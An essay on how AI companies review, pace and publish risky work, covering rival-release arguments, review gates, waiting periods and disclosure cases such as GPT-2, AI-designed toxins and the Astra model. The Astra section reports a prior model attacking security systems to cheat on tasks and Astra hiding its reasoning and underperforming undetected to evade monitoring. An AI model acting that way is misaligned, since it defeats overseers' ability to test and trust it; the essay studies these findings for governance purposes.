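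Even if a rival is certain to release the same work six months later, the company is still responsible for the harm during those six months. If the product team persuades reviewers to raise their estimate of the chance of a rival release from 60% to 100%, the estimated marginal harm falls by more than half, so someone outside the team should make that estimate. A rival's published results or announced launch date are better evidence than a rumor.

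The same discount applies to the benefits, though people who use the rival to discount the harm often forget this. Suppose the tool would save honest shops $15 million a year, or $30 million over two years. If the rival might provide the same savings, the company's release adds only $16.5 million of them. The comparison changes from $30 million of benefit against $40 million of harm to $16.5 million against $22 million. Both figures fall by 45%, so the release still does more harm than good.

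Safeguards can make a release worthwhile even when the prospect of a rival's release does not. Suppose that identity checks halve the misuse and reduce the benefit to honest users by 10%, while the rival would release without any checks. The company's version would then add $11 million of harm and about $15 million of benefit, so releasing it would be worthwhile.

The rival mainly changes the company's own revenue, so revenue belongs on a separate line. A careful company's product could still replace a more dangerous one among honest customers, but criminals are unlikely to leave a careless rival for a company that checks their identity.

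The argument also fails when every lab uses it. If two labs are each certain that the other will release the same tool on the same day, each calculates a marginal harm of zero, but together they cause $40 million of harm. As in the race model, each lab's choice makes sense given what it expects of the other, and both expectations come true.

Expected values can also make very different risks look alike. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $200 billion disaster has the same expected cost as card theft that steadily costs shops $20 million a year. But shops can recover from card theft, and the chance of the disaster is so small that it is hard to estimate. For disasters on that scale, a company should set a limit on risk and not relax it because of any forecast about a rival.

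### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every lab is careful, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous model can be much higher than the chance that any particular lab does. Suppose five labs can each release the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%.

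If five labs independently decide whether to release a dangerous result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. One release is enough to cause the harm, and the labs that judged correctly can't undo it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. With ten labs, the chance would be 65%. To bring it down to 10% with five labs, each would have to cut its own error rate to about 2%.

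Real labs don't judge independently. They read the same papers and use many of the same tests, so they may all make the same mistake or all avoid it. If their judgments always matched, the chance of a release would be 10%. The true chance is probably between 10% and 41%.

In this example, a lab that correctly holds back faces a 34% chance that one of the other four labs will release the work. That is a serious risk, but holding back would still prevent the release about two times in three. The curse therefore does not show that a rival will release anyway.

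A lab can also learn from its rivals' caution. Suppose it initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that every lab judges correctly 90% of the time. If its own reviewers then decide the model is safe, it should be 90% confident that they are right. If another lab has independently decided that a similar model is unsafe, that confidence should fall to 50%. If two other labs have, it should fall to 10%.

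Companies rarely know this much about one another. A rival may have withheld its model because it was too expensive to run. Still, when a company is about to be the first to release a dangerous capability, its reviewers should ask whether others could have released it earlier and, if so, why they didn't.

### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

Some companies have written rivals into their safety rules. In the framework of April 2025, OpenAI says it may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then make the change only if it:

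- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

According to METR, Google DeepMind's framework suggests that a model's security against theft may be adequate if it is at least as strong as that of other models with similar capabilities or risks. This is a looser standard than OpenAI's, which requires the company to stay ahead of other developers.

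There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's clause. Once criminals can use an unprotected model, strict limits on a similar one may do little except annoy honest users. A company that keeps those limits may also lose customers to the careless developer. OpenAI has since argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If a company is going to lower its safeguards under pressure, doing so under published conditions is better than doing so in secret.

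The main objection is that the most careless company ends up setting the standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective than the rival, but nearly ten times as many attempts would succeed on its model. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

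If several labs adopted the clause, they could not keep undercutting one another, because each would have to stay above the lab it was reacting to. But they could all end up only slightly above the worst lab in the industry.

The clause is also easiest to justify when the rival's model is a full substitute. In that case, honest users can already get the benefits from the rival, so lowering the safeguards helps the company more than the public.

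Outsiders would find it hard to check how far OpenAI had gone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for misuse safeguards. Rivals can also affect a decision without the clause, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. The framework does not apply the clause's three conditions to that judgment.

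OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, 2026, when it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The rewrite OpenAI announced in August could still change or remove the clause.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. Companies that sign it promise to proceed only if the systemic risks from their own model are acceptable, and the measure METR quotes has no exception for when a rival has lower standards.

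A company can lower its standards without a special clause by rewriting the whole policy. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy under competitive pressure in February 2026. Removing OpenAI's clause would therefore not guarantee that OpenAI kept its safeguards the same.

A company that wants such a clause could make it harder to abuse. An outside tester should confirm what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, and the board's safety committee should approve any change. Because the rival may fix its safeguards, the lower standard should expire after, say, 90 days unless the committee renews it. The company should also set a minimum level of protection that applies whatever its rivals do.

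## Fitting review to a development schedule

Reviewers who examine a finished model just before launch can test exactly what customers will get, but by then they can change very little. Suppose a company has spent $200 million training a model and has announced a launch on June 1. On May 20, reviewers discover that the training data included thousands of working cyberattacks. The team could have removed them in an afternoon in January, but doing so now would mean training the model again. The realistic choices are to add a filter, restrict who can use the model, or delay the launch.

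An AI model can cause some harms before it is launched. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists three: a thief may copy the model, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended. METR wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, at the latest. It also points out that training is harder to undo than deployment. A company that withdraws a product still has the model file, which someone could steal.

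### Work that can come before training

Most of the preparation for a review doesn't require a finished model, according to Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Before the final training run, a company can:

- work out, step by step, how the model might cause harm;
- decide how much risk it will tolerate, such as a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure;
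- set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and for how well the safeguards must work if the model reaches them;
- forecast which safeguards it will need, from the way abilities grew in earlier models.

Testers do the rest later, measuring the model against the thresholds and attacking it without a fixed list of risks to find hazards nobody predicted.

For the tool that finds flaws in online shops, the company might decide in January that if the model can break into 20 of 50 practice shops, the company's monitoring must catch 95% of simulated thieves. If testers find in May that the model breaks into 23 shops and the monitoring catches 85% of the thieves, the rule that Campos and colleagues propose would stop development until the monitoring improves. A manager who wanted to continue anyway would have to change a threshold that the company wrote down before anyone knew the test results.

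They also observe that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks. In practice, a company's main option is to adjust how capable the model becomes, mostly during training.

The framework borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It is a proposal, so nobody knows how much time it would save an AI company. Forecasts can also miss a hazard. One example in the paper is a model that can read very long documents. Such a model may help an attacker by using knowledge from files the attacker supplies, and an assessment that considered only what the model learned in training would overlook this.

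### Five gates

The table shows one possible sequence of gates, using the review body and board committee from the charter above.

| Gate | Documents due | Who decides | Permitted outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project approval | The short form and, for hazardous work, a plan that names the possible harm | A screener, or the review body if the project needs full review | Start, start with conditions, redesign, refuse |
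| Before a large training run | Thresholds, a forecast of dangerous abilities, a list of the data, a containment plan and a dissent report | The review body | Train, remove some data or tasks, train only up to a set point, refuse |
| Before internal deployment | Test results, the permissions the model will have and a monitoring plan | The review body | Allow staff use, allow it with fewer users or permissions, keep the model isolated, stop work on it |
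| Before release | The safety case, outside testers' findings and a log of problems during staff use | The review body, plus the board's safety committee if the model has reached a capability threshold | Release, offer managed access, delay, refuse |
| After release | Reports of misuse and incidents, new test results and a list of changes to the model | The review body, every six months or after a serious incident | Continue, add safeguards, restrict access, withdraw the model |

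Most projects would need only the first gate, because they don't produce a model or product of their own. A long training run may need extra checks along the way, since a forecast from January could be wrong by March.

The last gate exists because some dangerous abilities may not appear until people use a model for real work, as CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues. A model can also change after release. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under its EU commitments, OpenAI reconsiders the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months and must revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration adds risk.

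Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises a serious objection to gates that rely on safety cases. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers will therefore lack firm principles for judging these cases and will face heavy pressure to let work continue, so companies may carry on as before "with a stamp of approval." Westover also compares late gates to waiting until the edge of a cliff to brake.

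Earlier gates partly address the point about braking, but not the first objection. If nobody can say what evidence would be enough, a company could collect five approvals instead of one. Reviewers should therefore be free to conclude that nobody knows whether a model is safe, and to keep it isolated for that reason alone.

### OpenAI's three stages

The stages that OpenAI described in November 2026 resemble the later gates. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's account.

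| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment, with no internet access during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure | The model's own good behavior, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | The model's own good behavior, filters and investigation of misuse |

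OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation at first. Research can also involve larger systems than any customer uses. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work on a single mathematical problem.

OpenAI says that letting staff use a model is a major change in risk. Before doing so, it tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. Before a public release, it runs more tests, and outsiders test the most capable models. Staff then review again the warnings that monitoring produced during internal use. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can hold back a release or stop training, as it did twice in 2026.

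This is much better than a single launch review, but it differs from the five gates in three ways. First, the stages begin with training, so they include no decision about whether to pursue a research question. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases do cover part of the second gate. Second, the advisory group "may" check the decision at each stage, whereas the gates require a check. Third, OpenAI relies mainly on continuous investigation after release. This finds individual criminals faster than a meeting every six months, but it doesn't require anyone to review, on a set date, whether the model should stay on sale.

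### When time runs out

A company also has to decide how long each review may take. There are four basic rules.

| Rule | What happens if time runs out | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline for reviewers | The project passes, stays blocked or goes to someone more senior, depending on the default | Reviewers rush to finish |
| Minimum testing period | Reviewers may now decide, but don't have to | The minimum becomes the usual maximum |
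| Clock that stops while information is missing | The clock can't run out until the team answers | Reviewers ask needless questions to gain time |
| No clock | Time never formally runs out, so the launch date becomes the real deadline | Difficult cases wait for months, or managers find a way around the review |

The most dangerous combination is a fixed deadline with approval by default. Suppose reviewers have ten working days, and silence counts as consent. A team that gets a difficult question on day three gains by waiting until day nine to answer. A manager can get more projects approved by cutting the number of reviewers, without arguing that any project is safe. The hardest cases are the most likely to run late, so the rule would tend to approve the projects that most needed attention.

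Refusing projects by default when their review is late is safer than approving them, but it lets reviewers kill a project by ignoring it. A better rule is to withhold approval and send the late case to the board's safety committee, so that nobody gains much from delay.

The EU's code of practice treats a minimum of 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The paper also lists GPT-5, which apparently had the longest documented period of outside access among recent models when the list appeared. METR got access on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the launch on August 7, and shared preliminary results on August 1, which left OpenAI six days to act on them. A minimum period should end well before the launch so that the developer has time to fix any problems found.

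A company could combine these rules. Testing takes at least 20 working days, and reviewers then have five more to decide. The clock stops if the team hasn't supplied an item on a list both sides agreed beforehand. If the reviewers are late, the safety committee has ten working days to reply. The process takes up to 35 working days, or seven weeks, plus any time the team spends answering questions. Managers should therefore avoid announcing a launch date less than seven weeks after submitting the documents.

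### A compulsory wait before internal use

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a law requiring companies to wait a minimum period before using a new model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that involve memory, long tasks or many copies of a model working together.

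The rule would apply to each checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. The wait would start when the company sent an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of the exact file. Because any change to the file changes the hash, the company couldn't test one model and quietly use another. A family of models would come under the rule once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Training could continue during the wait. annawang decided against blocking it, partly because a block would give companies a reason to submit fewer checkpoints.

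The proposal would protect testing time, because if training finishes late, staff use starts late too. A law would also bind the company's rivals in the same country. But several problems remain:

- "Substantially more capable" needs a definition, and the penalty for wrongly claiming that a model falls outside the rule is still undecided.
- If testers find a flaw on day nine and the company fixes it, the fixed model has a new hash. Restarting the wait would discourage small fixes, but skipping it would let staff use a model that nobody has fully tested.
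- Ten calendar days include only six to eight working days, far fewer than the 20 in the EU code.
- A hash proves which model the company submitted and when, but not that anyone tested it well.
- Safety testing is exempt, so a wait would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

Amodei has proposed a longer but narrower wait. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

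Most of the debate about these waits is about how much they would slow AI progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland expects that with a 14-day wait, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they aren't independent.

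These figures disappoint people who hoped to gain years. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would add a limit on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, which would slow progress immediately. But a small delay helps a company that only wants time to test, because it makes the wait easier to adopt.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, suggests instead that labs use only publicly released models for their own research. This would stop a company from keeping its strongest research tool secret, but it would also give researchers a reason to push for an early release. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against the opposite mistake of delaying a public release while development and internal use continue. A separate review for internal use helps with both problems, since reviewers can restrict staff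 use without hurrying the release.

### How a small backlog becomes a long one

None of these rules works if reviewers don't have time for the cases. Suppose a team of specialists can screen ten projects a week, or one every half day. If eight arrive each week, a project takes half a week on average from arrival to decision. If arrivals rise by 19%, to 9.5 a week, the average time quadruples to two weeks.

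The average time in weeks is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals), so 1 ÷ (10 − 8) = 0.5 and 1 ÷ (10 − 9.5) = 2. This formula describes the simplest standard queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1. It assumes that:

- projects arrive at random and independently of one another;
- the work on each one varies randomly around the half-day average (following an exponential distribution);
- the team handles one project at a time, in order of arrival;
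- nobody withdraws a project, and the rates stay the same for long enough for the queue to settle.

| Arrivals per week | Time the team is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of projects in hand | Projects that take over two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 4 | 2% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 | 14% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 | 37% |
| 10 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Almost all, eventually |

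The delay comes from uneven demand. Reviewers can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one, and a team that is busy 95% of the time clears a backlog slowly. At 9.5 arrivals a week, more than a third of decisions would miss a two-week deadline, although a typical case needs only half a day of work.

A company should therefore plan for its reviewers to be busy about 80% of the time, even though this will look wasteful to a manager who sees specialists with a free day each week. If the team above could screen 11 projects a week instead of ten, a 10% increase in capacity, the average time at 9.5 arrivals a week would fall by two-thirds, from two weeks to a little over three working days.

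Real delays could be longer, because teams tend to submit work in bunches before a launch, or shorter, if screening times vary less. If every screening took exactly half a day, the average delay at 9.5 arrivals a week would be about one week. Complete forms make screening times more predictable, so they are worth insisting on.

A fast track moves the delay to other projects without removing it. The next table is based on a hypothetical team that receives 9.5 cases a week and finishes its current case before starting a priority one.

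| Share of projects on the fast track | Average time on the fast track | Average time for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 working day | 2.2 weeks |
| 50% | 1.4 working days | 3.7 weeks |
| 80% | 2.5 working days | 8 weeks |

If every project with a launch date gets priority, research without one may wait for two months, however hazardous it is, and its team will be tempted to start without approval. A company should keep the fast track small by reserving it for urgent safety work and cases that reviewers can finish in an hour. Reviewing these short cases first reduces the average wait, because many teams get answers sooner and the others lose little time.

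### Emergency changes

A delay can be dangerous, for example when criminals have found a way around a model's safeguards and engineers have a corrected version ready. In *The Freeze Paradox* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), the summary of a conference talk, two Netflix employees make a similar point about ordinary software. When a company freezes all changes after a failure, security patches have to wait, and a backlog of changes goes live at once when the freeze ends.

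The waiting-period proposal has an exception for such cases. An auditor could let a company use one named checkpoint early, to respond to one specific incident, and a public body would later confirm or revoke the permission. A company could set up its own emergency route along the same lines:

1. Grounds. Serious harm is happening or likely within days, a normal review would take too long to prevent it, and the team proposes the smallest change that would help. A rival's launch or a missed deadline doesn't count.
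2. Approver. The chair of the review body decides, or one named deputy if the chair is unavailable. Neither may work for the team that wants the change.
3. Limits. The approval covers one version of a model, for one purpose, and expires after ten working days.
4. Later review. A full review starts on the next working day. If it isn't finished when the approval expires, the company reverses the change, unless the board's safety committee agrees that this would bring the harm back.

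The federal pathogen policy allows faster review of research that is critical to national security. An AI company should not copy this provision, because managers could claim that almost any powerful model qualifies. Nobody needs the emergency route to switch a model off, because the safety engineer on duty can already do so.

The review body should report each use of the route to the safety committee. One or two uses a year may be genuine emergencies. If there are ten, mostly in the week before a launch, either the grounds for using the route are too broad or the normal review is too slow.

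## Deciding what to publish, release or hold back

Reviewers who approve a project still have to decide what to share with outsiders. Suppose a team finds a way to remove the safeguards from several companies' models. It could publish the whole method, warn only the affected companies, or tell nobody, and some of these choices cannot be undone.

### Options from open to closed

| Option | What it protects against | Can the company reverse it? |
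|---|---|---|
| Full publication of a paper, code or model | Nothing directly, though outsiders can find errors and build defenses | No, because people keep copies |
| Delay | Misuse before defenders have fixed the problem | Yes, until the publication date |
| Redaction | Readers copying the missing steps, unless they can work them out | It can add the missing steps later, but can't withdraw the rest |
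| Staged release, with weaker versions first | Harms that nobody predicted, if they appear in the weaker versions | It can cancel the next stage, but can't recall models that people have downloaded |
| Managed access | Misuse by people who fail the checks | It can cut users off, but they keep what they have learned or copied |
| Keeping the result internal | Misuse by outsiders, unless they steal or rediscover it | Yes, it can publish later |

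A company can combine these. It might delay a paper, leave out some details and offer them to approved researchers.

For a trained model, the main question is whether to let people download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Amodei has argued that a developer who releases the weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Supporters of open models see this lack of control as a benefit, because no single company decides who can use them. Critics add that companies with closed models, such as Anthropic, would gain from rules that hold back open ones. That is a good reason to examine these companies' policy proposals carefully, but weights are still hard to recall once people have downloaded them.

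A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic turned them off for everyone, according to a news item below the Sherwood News article *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

Because a company can almost always release more later, reviewers who can't agree should choose the more restrictive option and set a date to reconsider it. Without a date, a temporary restriction can easily become permanent, leaving people unable to defend themselves against a flaw they have never heard of. Withholding also achieves little if publication would add little risk, for example because the method is already in a textbook.

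### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a few lines of text into a plausible news story. It came in four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (weights). OpenAI published a paper and the smallest version but withheld the others because it feared people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text. In May it described the plan as a staged release, which would give people time to study each version before the next came out. It released the largest version in November.

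Shevlane reconstructs the decision in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a study based on 42 interviews with people in AI research. OpenAI staff tried the model during development and shared samples with one another. One senior employee generated fake news about Brexit while waiting in an airport. Some colleagues urged OpenAI not to release the model before the November 2018 US elections.

OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model partly because it feared misuse. Staff also wanted to set a precedent while the stakes were low, because they expected much more dangerous models within a few years. They were also watching Google, whose researchers had mentioned in January 2019 that a related system might generate long, realistic articles. OpenAI wanted to speak first so that it could frame the discussion.

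OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 depended on other labs not releasing similar models, and many of them could build one. An undergraduate reproduced GPT-2 that year, and in August, before OpenAI released the full-size model, two recent computer science graduates published their own version of it. OpenAI's license asked people to use GPT-2 "responsibly" but didn't define the word, and Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce it.

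Many researchers took OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as self-promotion. Calling a model dangerously capable implies that it is a breakthrough, and some thought GPT-2 was only a small improvement on earlier work. Others objected that by withholding the full model, OpenAI had made it harder for them to study the risks it was worried about.

*Too dangerous to release* notes that GPT-2 was very weak by current standards, so the lack of a disaster shows little about whether delaying its release helped. The GPT-2 case did show that a staged release limits access only until someone else can copy the work. Before starting a staged release, reviewers should estimate how long copying would take and decide what evidence from one stage would stop the next.

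### The drug designers who had not considered misuse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used AI to search for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory invited it to speak at a conference about how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons. While preparing the talk, the company's scientists tested whether their software could also design toxic molecules. The software generated about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. The scientists did not make any of them.

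Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the experiment in 2022 in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They admitted they had not thought about misuse before, although the company had worked on predicting toxicity for years. They published the result as a warning to other chemists, without listing the molecules, and said they would restrict access to the company's models.

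There was a reasonable case for publishing a short account that left out the molecules. The software's users could hardly take precautions against a danger they had not imagined, and the account gave an attacker little beyond the idea. But the idea may also have been new to some attackers, and the paper could not leave it out because its purpose was to report it.

The dangerous list already existed by the time anyone had a manuscript to review. A reviewer who had seen the plan first could have asked whether a much smaller test would make the same point, who would have access to the output, and when the team would delete it. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends, for similar reasons, that research leaders consider possible harms earlier. It also recommends praising researchers who identify harmful consequences. Without such praise, the next team to make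 such a discovery may keep quiet about it.

### Microsoft's wait for a patch

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested the sequence of a dangerous protein. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers working entirely on computers found that AI tools could redesign proteins such as ricin so that the software missed them.

They handled the discovery as security researchers handle a software flaw that has no fix yet. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the process went as follows:

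1. The researchers told a small group of people at a workshop on AI and biosecurity, who agreed that the flaw was real.
2. They worked in confidence for ten months with outside partners to test the screening software and improve it. Four commercial DNA suppliers took part, according to *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025).
3. They waited to publish until the improvements were in wide use.
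4. They asked government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts what to disclose. Some wanted everything in the open so that others could reproduce the work, and others wanted to hold more back.
5. They published the paper in *Science* in October 2025 and put the sensitive data and code under managed access.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls that access. Researchers must give their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, and approved users sign agreements that include confidentiality terms. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, and the rules specify what happens to the archive if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this, so access doesn't depend on Microsoft's annual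 budget.

Microsoft's process is a good one for a company to copy. The delay had a clear purpose, a specific event would end it, and an outside body controlled access. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, by contrast, had no patch to wait for and no small group of defenders who could install one. However, the account of Microsoft's process is the company's own, and the approach would be much harder to use for a flaw that thousands of organizations had to fix.

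### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers had proposed it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets cryptographic standards, as one that even a quantum computer could not break. It had survived two rounds of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours of work. The attack cut the expected computation needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break.

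According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company told HAWK's designers about its attack in June. It consulted academics to check its findings and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On July 28 it published the attack and, in coordination with the designers, announced it on NIST's public mailing list. It also released working code, but only for HAWK's smallest version, according to The Hacker News (2026).

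Anthropic was right to publish the attack almost in full. No product used HAWK, so the attack put nobody's data at risk. NIST publishes its candidates so that people will try to break them, and if Anthropic had kept the attack secret, NIST might have adopted a weak standard.

The time before publication also allowed Anthropic to check the work. The HAWK attack was easy to verify by running it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method behind a second result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, was correct. A false alarm about a widely used cipher could lead to a lot of expensive work, so reviewers should ask for verification before they approve a warning.

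Anthropic raises but does not answer the harder question of what researchers should do if a model breaks a system that people already use. DNA suppliers could update their screening software within months, but replacing a cipher built into bank cards or cars might take years. Publishing after 90 days would leave most users exposed, but a company that waited for everyone to upgrade would be relying on a secret that others might soon discover, since the HAWK attack cost only about $100,000 in computing.

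No fixed delay suits both cases. A company that uses a model to search for weaknesses in deployed ciphers should therefore agree on a procedure before the search begins, including who receives the first warning, which government agency to inform, and who may set the publication date. It should do this when it reviews the proposed search, because nobody yet knows whose product will turn out to be broken.

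### Astra and the Critical threshold

A company that releases a general-purpose model has to control what people do with it afterward. OpenAI faced an especially difficult version of this problem with Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its *Preparedness Framework*. It expanded testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

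- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI evaluated Astra with automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and during it Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert assessments, Astra broke out of a protected web browser and took full control of a protected operating system. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on September 1 and released it two days later.

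Under the framework, a Critical model needs stronger safeguards both during development and before release. OpenAI judged that Astra's were enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. They addressed two dangers, criminals using the model and the model taking harmful actions on its own:

- Access. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first. OpenAI planned to extend this to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.
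- Misuse. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and made it more cautious with accounts that looked risky.
- Monitoring. Automated systems check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that seems unauthorized.
- Internal use. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it, and required it to pass tests of its behavior before staff could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

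In tests of known tricks for getting around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and the other safeguards would catch some of them, so reviewers can't use the refusal rate alone to judge how safe the release was.

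OpenAI also gave each model very hard hacking tasks in which it could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could deliberately underperform without detection when testers told it to evade monitoring. There is no sign that Astra did this in the cheating test, but its good result is less reassuring because it is harder to monitor.

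OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Such interruptions can drive customers to competitors. At about the same time, Anthropic announced that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users' cybersecurity sessions about 60% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). We can't tell from these percentages alone whether Anthropic made its filters more accurate or looser.

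OpenAI delayed the release, limited the most dangerous use and disclosed a weakness in its own monitoring, which is much more than a company would do if it cared only about the launch date. But it judged its own safeguards, and its announcement described how it would expand access without naming any result that would lead it to restrict access again. Reviewers should include the conditions for both expanding and restricting access in the release decision, since customers will often ask for wider access and there may be nobody asking to reduce it.

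### When secrecy is good for business

A company may delay a paper, remove passages or block it because the results are dangerous or because they are embarrassing. Authors and outsiders then can't tell whether the company is protecting the public or itself.

In 2020, Google added a review of "sensitive topics" to its usual checks on research papers. It asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain subjects, Reuters reported (*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'*, Insurance Journal, 2020). These subjects included bias in Google's services, the oil industry, China, religion and self-driving vehicles. They could cause a company political or legal trouble, but most have little to do with whether someone could use a paper to cause serious harm.

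In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone," but not to hide real challenges. Their draft had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and political polarization. The published version instead described how the systems could promote accurate information and diverse content.

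Another paper showed that an AI system could reveal personal data and copyrighted text from its training material. After more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers, the authors removed a discussion of how this might break the law, and Google published the paper. A hazard review might instead have cut details that helped someone extract the data, but it would have kept a clear account of who could be harmed.

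Google declined to comment on the Reuters report. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, had earlier defended its handling of Timnit Gebru's paper by saying that the paper dwelled on possible harms and ignored work to reduce them. He also said that Google supported research on AI ethics, had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, and was improving its review process. That volume suggests that Google was not suppressing the whole subject, though it doesn't resolve the complaints about particular papers.

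In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Its sources were seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers held some papers for up to six months and blocked others, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad. They also blocked some papers on weaknesses in competitors' models to avoid appearing hostile.

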